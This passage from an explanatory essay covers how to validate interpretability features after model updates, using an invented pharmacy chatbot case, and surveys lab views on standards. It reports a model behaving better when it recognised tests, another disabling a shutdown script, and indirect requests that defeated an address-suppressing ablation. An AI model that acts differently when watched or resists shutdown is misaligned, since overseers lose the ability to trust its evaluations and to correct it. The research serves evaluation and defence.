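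They also compared types of latent in GPT-2. Latents that respond to structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred fairly well. Latents that respond to meaning, such as mentions of food, tended to transfer either well or badly. A dosage latent responds to meaning, so the average result for a dictionary would be little help in predicting how well it transfers.

### How a crosscoder can invent a new feature

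The engineer could train one dictionary on both versions at once and look for differences, instead of moving an old dictionary. In this kind of dictionary, called a crosscoder, each latent has a single value but two decoder directions, one for each model. If a latent's direction for the base model has zero length, researchers have often concluded that only the chat model has the concept.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that this conclusion is often wrong when training uses the older sparsity penalty, which grows with the lengths of both directions. The paper identifies two causes.

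One is complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes an amount s to a model's activation, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2, as in the small example at the start. Training chooses the contribution c that minimises

(s − c)² + 0.2c

If a concept contributes s in a model, the best value for the crosscoder to assign it there is s − 0.1, or zero if s is below 0.1. A concept that contributes 1 in the chat model and 0.08 in the base model therefore gets 0.9 in the chat model and zero in the base model, so it looks new in the chat model even though both models have it.

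The other cause, latent decoupling, can affect even a concept that is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared latent whose two directions each have length 1, or with two separate latents, one for each model. When the concept is present at a value of 1, the penalty is 2 either way, so training does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a "base-only" latent and a "chat-only" latent point in exactly the same direction.

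To check for both problems, they find the multiple of a supposedly chat-only latent's direction that best fits the base model's activations, then divide it by the same quantity for the chat model. They calculate this ratio separately for the reconstruction and the reconstruction error. Low ratios mean the concept is specific to the chat model.

On Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in a crosscoder with the older penalty failed the check, while most of the chat-only latents in a BatchTopK crosscoder passed. BatchTopK doesn't penalise length, and it limits how many latents can fire, so two latents for one concept use up two places.

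Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affected behaviour. They added some of the BatchTopK latents' chat contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Adding the half of the latents that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap in predictions over the first nine tokens of an answer, while adding the other half closed 6%.

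Minder and colleagues acknowledge that even a good crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to fire in different places. Galichin and colleagues found changes of the second kind. If a crosscoder shows a new dosage latent after an update, the engineer still has to find out what happened to the old one.

### Other model families and reasoning training

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoders to models with different architectures. It addresses the opposite concern, that standard crosscoders favour shared latents and miss those that only one model has. Its design reserves part of the dictionary for each model and shares the rest, which isolates exclusive latents better than a standard crosscoder does. Because the design decides in advance which latents are exclusive, a check like Minder and colleagues' would be sensible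 for them.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, report a feature space that Llama, Mistral and Qwen models share. They used an SAE on a Llama model to find concepts missing from a training set, had the model write examples of them, and fine-tuned all three models on those examples. On a test of detecting toxic messages, scores rose from 39% to 49% for Llama, from 28% to 47% for Mistral and from 51% to 68% for Qwen.

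This is weak evidence that features transfer, because only text moved between the models. Useful examples of toxic messages would probably help any model. The same Llama model reached between 44% and 59% when trained on data generated with other methods that didn't use SAE features.

Training a model to reason step by step may change it in different ways from training it to chat, and there is less evidence on the effects of reasoning training. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) trains a crosscoder on versions of a Llama model from before and after reasoning training, finds latents that affect how likely the model is to write "wait", and steers with them. It uses the older sparsity penalty, so any latents that seem new need checking. It doesn't test whether the labels in an existing dictionary still apply after the training. Galichin and colleagues cite work in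 which reasoning training amplified a direction for backtracking that the base model already had, which suggests old latents could remain but fire in new situations.

### After each update

The pharmacy should keep a copy of the old model, a fixed set of texts, and the latent's values on them, because most of these checks compare the two versions. The studies above used the checks separately, and the order suggested here starts with those that take the least work.

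| Check | What to measure | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | The similarity of old and new activations on the fixed texts | Expect the other checks to fail too, but run them |
| Reconstruction | Variance explained and loss added, on real chats with their special markers | Fine-tune the SAE on the new model's activations |
| Firing pattern | The correlation between the latent's old and new values on the fixed texts | Collect the passages that fire it now, and write a new label |
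| Detection | Missed doses and false alarms on new replies that a pharmacist has marked | Reset the threshold if the ranking is still good; otherwise choose new latents or train a probe |
| Steering | The target and side effects at each strength, next to a prompt | Choose latents again by their effect in the new model |

An alarm can stay in use if it passes the detection check, even if reconstruction has worsened. Steering needs its own check regardless of the other results. If the engineer fine-tunes the SAE or moves it with an affine map, they have to repeat the last three checks, because the latents have changed as well as the model.

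The detection check can be fairly small. If the alarm catches all of 59 new replies that state a dose, the engineer can be 95% confident that it still catches at least 95% of such replies. If it misses one, the engineer needs 93 replies to reach the same conclusion. As before, the sample should include each kind of dose.

The pharmacy could also leave the alarm on the old model and have that model read each reply the new one writes, much as Rakuten runs a separate model for its detectors. The latent, its label and its dictionary then stay the same, and only the text changes. The engineer still has to repeat the detection check, because the new chatbot may phrase doses differently, and the pharmacy has to pay to run two models. This option doesn't work for steering, which has to change the activations of the model that writes the reply.

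## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The pharmacy's engineer has now measured the feature's hit rates and side effects and listed the gaps in the evidence, but the pharmacy still has to decide whether to use the feature. The same failure rate can be acceptable in one job and unacceptable in another, so the decision depends on how much harm a failure would do, what else would catch it, and how well a simpler method would work. The following case, which uses invented numbers, takes one latent through the chain for two jobs.

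### Two proposals for one latent

The engineer finds a latent labelled "personal data" in a dictionary trained on the base version of the chatbot's model. It fires on postal addresses, dates of birth and people's names in web pages. It fires more weakly on the same text in the chat version, so the engineer lowers its threshold. Two colleagues then suggest uses for it.

A pharmacy wants to flag customers' messages for review. It stores these messages to improve its chatbot, after a simple filter has removed phone numbers and email addresses. An employee would read each flagged message and delete any remaining personal data.

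The other wants to suppress personal data in the chatbot's replies. Family accounts hold details of several people, but the pharmacy's software currently gives the chatbot only the details of whoever has logged in, so it can't tell a customer when her mother's delivery will arrive. Under the proposal, the chatbot would have access to the whole account, and the engineer would ablate the latent while the chatbot writes so that it doesn't reveal anyone's address.

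### Flagging stored messages

Flagging doesn't require the effect link. Before testing, the engineer writes down the claim that the latent will catch at least 90% of each kind of message with personal data and flag at most 2% of messages without any. Employees then read 6,000 stored messages and find 600 with personal data.

| What the message contains | Messages | Caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% limit) |
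|---|---|---|---|
| An address | 300 | 300 | 1% |
| A date of birth | 150 | 144 | 8% |
| Only a name | 150 | 111 | 33% |

The latent also flags 81 of the 5,400 other messages, or 1.5%.

Catching all 300 addresses doesn't prove that the latent never misses one. If it misses a share p of addresses, the chance that it catches all of n independent examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

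(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

For 300 examples, the limit is about 1%. A latent that missed one address in a hundred would still pass this test without a miss about one time in twenty. A single miss would have raised the limit to about 1.6%, and the engineer would have needed 473 examples to bring it back to 1%. Repeats also provide less evidence, so 300 messages from ten customers who each write their address the same way every time would provide little more evidence than ten messages.

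Addresses and dates of birth meet their targets, but names don't. The pharmacy can look for names by comparing messages with its customer list, so the engineer drops names from the claim. Each kind of information had its own target from the start, so the engineer isn't choosing the favourable results afterwards.

The engineer then looks for the best alternative and finds that it is a linear probe. Like Rakuten, the pharmacy can't train on real customers' data, so the probe has to learn from made-up messages. With the same share of false flags, the probe catches 426 of the 450 messages that contain an address or a date of birth, while the latent catches 444.

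To compare them in money, the engineer estimates

expected cost = cases × miss rate × share that other safeguards also miss × cost of each

Suppose 1,500 of each month's messages contain an address or a date of birth, and no other safeguard would catch those the detector misses. Only two employees read the stored messages, and the pharmacy deletes them after 90 days, so it puts the cost of a miss at £5. At the tested rates, the latent would miss 20 messages a month and the probe 80. Compared with having no detector, the latent would save £7,400 a month and the probe £7,100, a difference of only £300.

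That gain is uncertain. The latent caught 22 messages that the probe missed, and the probe caught 4 that the latent missed. The difference is 18/450, or 4 percentage points, with a typical error of √26/450, or about 1.1 points. The monthly gain is probably between £130 and £470, which exceeds the £50 it costs to run the dictionary, so the pharmacy decides to use the latent.

In most of the real experiments on detection, a trained probe beat a single latent. If the pharmacy gets similar results, it should use the probe, even when the latent meets every target. The pharmacy could also use the model's own neurons, which need neither a dictionary nor labelled examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

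### Suppressing addresses in replies

Ablation does need the effect link. The engineer writes 300 direct requests for another family member's address. The chatbot gives the address 240 times without ablation and never with the latent set to zero, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate under ablation is again about 1%.

The same limit allows much more harm here. In the flagging job, a 1% miss rate on 1,000 addresses a month would cost £50. If customers make 2,000 requests a month for a relative's details, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 leaks. Most would be harmless, but one could give a violent former partner someone's new address. The pharmacy puts the average cost of a leak at £1,000, so the leaks this test can't rule out could cost £20,000 a month.

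The proposal also increases the potential harm from errors by giving the chatbot more data. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute says of AI agents in general that the more access they have, the more harm they can do when they act incorrectly.

Ablation could let the chatbot answer 3,000 more questions a month, saving £6,000 in phone calls at £2 each. But a small software change that showed the chatbot relatives' delivery dates and nothing else would let it answer 2,400 of those questions. Ablation would save only £1,200 a month more than that change.

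The engineer can now calculate how many requests the ablated chatbot would have to handle without a leak before the gain covered the possible cost:

| Compared with | Monthly gain | Clean trials needed | Clean trials needed if a filter stops 90% of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current software | £6,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Software that also shows delivery dates | £1,200 | 5,000 | 500 |

A gain of £6,000 would pay for six leaks, or 0.3% of 2,000 requests, so ruling out a higher leak rate would take about 3/0.003 = 1,000 clean trials. A filter on outgoing replies would cut the number of clean trials needed by a factor of ten if it stopped 90% of the leaks that get past the ablation, but it will stop fewer if the same unusual wording defeats both. The 300 clean trials are enough in only one of the four cases, and that case leaves out the better software.

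Direct requests are also the easy ones. The engineer tries 200 indirect requests, asking for the address in Polish, one letter at a time or as part of a form, and the chatbot reveals it in 14 of them, or 7%. No number of clean direct requests can outweigh this, because someone who wants the address can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 7% chance, ten attempts succeed with probability

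1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

A linear probe can still recover the address from the ablated activations, so the ablation hides the information without removing it. Shone and Dunlap found something similar in public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

Ablation also makes the chatbot fail in 45 of 150 cases where customers ask it to confirm their own delivery address. The pharmacy rejects the proposal and changes the software instead.

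### Why one latent gets two verdicts

Kane's principle that more ambitious claims need more support explains most of the difference. The flagging claim is about how often the latent will catch two kinds of data in messages like the ones employees read, so a sample of such messages is direct evidence for it. The suppression claim is that the chatbot won't reveal an address however someone asks. A sample of requests can disprove that claim but can't come close to proving it, because the claim also covers requests nobody has thought of.

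The pharmacy could weaken the second claim to "ablation greatly reduces leaks in response to direct requests", which good evidence supports. But the weaker claim wouldn't justify showing the chatbot every address in the account.

The stakes can also change while the job stays the same. Suppose the pharmacy wanted to give the stored messages to outside researchers, and each missed address would then cost £1,000 instead of £5. The latent's 20 misses a month would cost £20,000, and the pharmacy would need a second detector or a person to read every message, even though the latent and its test results hadn't changed. It therefore makes little sense to call a feature "valid" without naming the job, the model and the other safeguards.

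### The written record

A short record keeps people from stretching the decision later. For the flagging job, it could look like this:

| Entry | Flagging stored messages |
|---|---|
| Claim | In the current chat model, the latent catches at least 90% of English messages that contain an address, and at least 90% of those that contain a date of birth. It flags at most 2% of messages without personal data. |
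| Evidence | It caught 300 of 300 addresses and 144 of 150 dates of birth, and flagged 81 of 5,400 other messages. It caught 4 points more than the best alternative. |
| Untested links | Nobody has tested flagging on messages in other languages or from customers who disguise their details. The claim doesn't cover changing the latent, which failed its tests in a separate proposal. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Stop and retest if the model or dictionary changes, if anyone outside the pharmacy will see the messages, or if a monthly check of 1,000 unflagged messages finds five or more misses. |

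The monthly check uses unflagged messages because all the misses are among them. At the tested rates, 1,000 unflagged messages would contain about one miss on average. If the miss rate rose to 10%, they would contain eight or nine, so five misses is a reasonable trigger.

The rejected proposal needs a record too. Otherwise, a year later, someone may find the clean result on 300 direct requests and propose the same thing again. The record should list the indirect requests that worked, since any new version would have to pass those first.

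Lan and colleagues propose automating part of this for interpretability research, with a system that links each claim to the experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on. If an assumption proves false, the system would downgrade the claim and alert the people who follow it. The pharmacy can do the same by hand using its conditions for withdrawal, but only if somebody is responsible for checking them.

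### Where laboratories and researchers draw the line

Google DeepMind's interpretability team now chooses projects by what they make possible. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting from a real goal and finding a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Success on a good proxy would change your view of how close you are to the goal. A lie detector that catches only statements like "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

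They apply this standard to their own work on SAEs. They spent much of 2024 on the method and improved the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but couldn't say how low the reconstruction error had to be for any particular purpose. In Kane's terms, they hadn't stated a claim for their measurements to support.

Nanda and colleagues describe a case at Anthropic in which the evidence was sufficient for its purpose. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When researchers subtracted a steering direction for test awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simpler kind of steering.

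That experiment supports the modest conclusion that the 0% rate of misbehaviour wasn't trustworthy. The direction removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, but this conclusion didn't require removing all of it. The claim that 8% was the model's true rate of misbehaviour outside tests would need much more evidence, because steering could have missed some of the awareness or caused some of the misbehaviour itself.

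Nanda and colleagues also advise trying the simplest method first. They investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team similarly now focuses more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may catch fewer problems. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line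 of defence.

A monitor that works alongside other safeguards is useful if it catches some of what they miss, even if nobody knows its exact miss rate. Before replacing those safeguards with the monitor, a company would need to know that rate, including for rare cases and for models that behave differently when someone is watching.

A method can still be useful when its validation is incomplete. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As with an SAE, training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true or readable explanations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions pointed to cases where the model internally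 represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. The researchers then checked these findings with independent methods.

This standard is sensible for producing leads, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. It wouldn't be enough to support a claim that a model has no hidden problems, since independent checks of the leads can't reveal problems the tool missed.

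Other researchers want the field to judge more of its work by its uses. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) rate interpretability research on how precisely it specifies an action and how well it shows that the action helps. They object to "grading on a curve", where researchers compare interpretability methods only with one another. They argue that a method should also beat ordinary alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in other settings and leave unrelated abilities intact.

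The pharmacy's flagging latent would do fairly well by these criteria, though it has been tested on only one model. The six-point checklist from Orgad and colleagues doesn't cover how rare failures must be for a given use, however. A feature could beat every baseline on average and still leak too many addresses, so a high-stakes use also needs a limit on the failure rate.

### Is it too early for standards?

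In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (March 2024), Olah and Jermyn warned interpretability researchers against copying the habits of mature sciences. Biologists discovered cells long before they could use cell counts to study disease. They argue that in a field still debating whether "features" are the right units, a number can look rigorous without measuring what people think it does. For example, their own team's new sparsity penalty looked good on the metrics until they inspected the features.

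Olah and Jermyn don't discuss validating features for new uses, but their argument suggests a serious objection to requiring it. Researchers will report fewer strange patterns if they must first complete a long series of tests, and the tests may be the wrong ones. For example, a standard written in early 2024 might well have relied on the share of loss recovered, which can be similar for dictionaries that differ greatly.

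The pharmacy's tests are for people who want to rely on a feature. People can explore a dictionary and publish what they find without running them. Orgad and colleagues also accept that exploratory research has value even when it has no immediate use.

The complaint that a metric may not track the property of interest is also a reason to do validation. Kane's method consists mostly of checking whether the metric tracks that property, and it doesn't require any particular statistic.

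Olah and Jermyn suggest trusting a finding without statistics when the pattern is too complex and structured to be noise or a fault of the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, one clear view was enough, even if he had looked at hundreds of dull objects first. This works well for showing that something exists. But a striking example of a latent firing on an address can't show how many addresses the latent misses, so the pharmacy has to count the misses.

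In practice, researchers disagree mostly about when to test. Nanda and colleagues suggest exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then looking for a task on which the findings help. They acknowledge that this could miss some breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of the field should do purely curiosity-driven research. They report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research.

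Lan and colleagues make a similar compromise on standards. They want guidelines that set only minimal requirements, stay open to revision and serve as "guides, not doctrines", partly because passing a checklist can make a study seem more rigorous than it is. For SAE features, they suggest checks for coverage and absorption much like the pharmacy's.

They also argue that practical success is not enough, because someone still has to define "steers well" and check whether the benchmark resembled the situations where people later used the method. As an example of what can go wrong without shared methods, they cite two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their results could not be compared because they used different experimental methods.

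Too much testing also wastes resources. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists false confidence and the diversion of resources among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety. Reading 6,000 messages is reasonable when the pharmacy will use the results every month. If an employee only wants a few example messages for a training session, reading the first twenty that the latent flags is enough.
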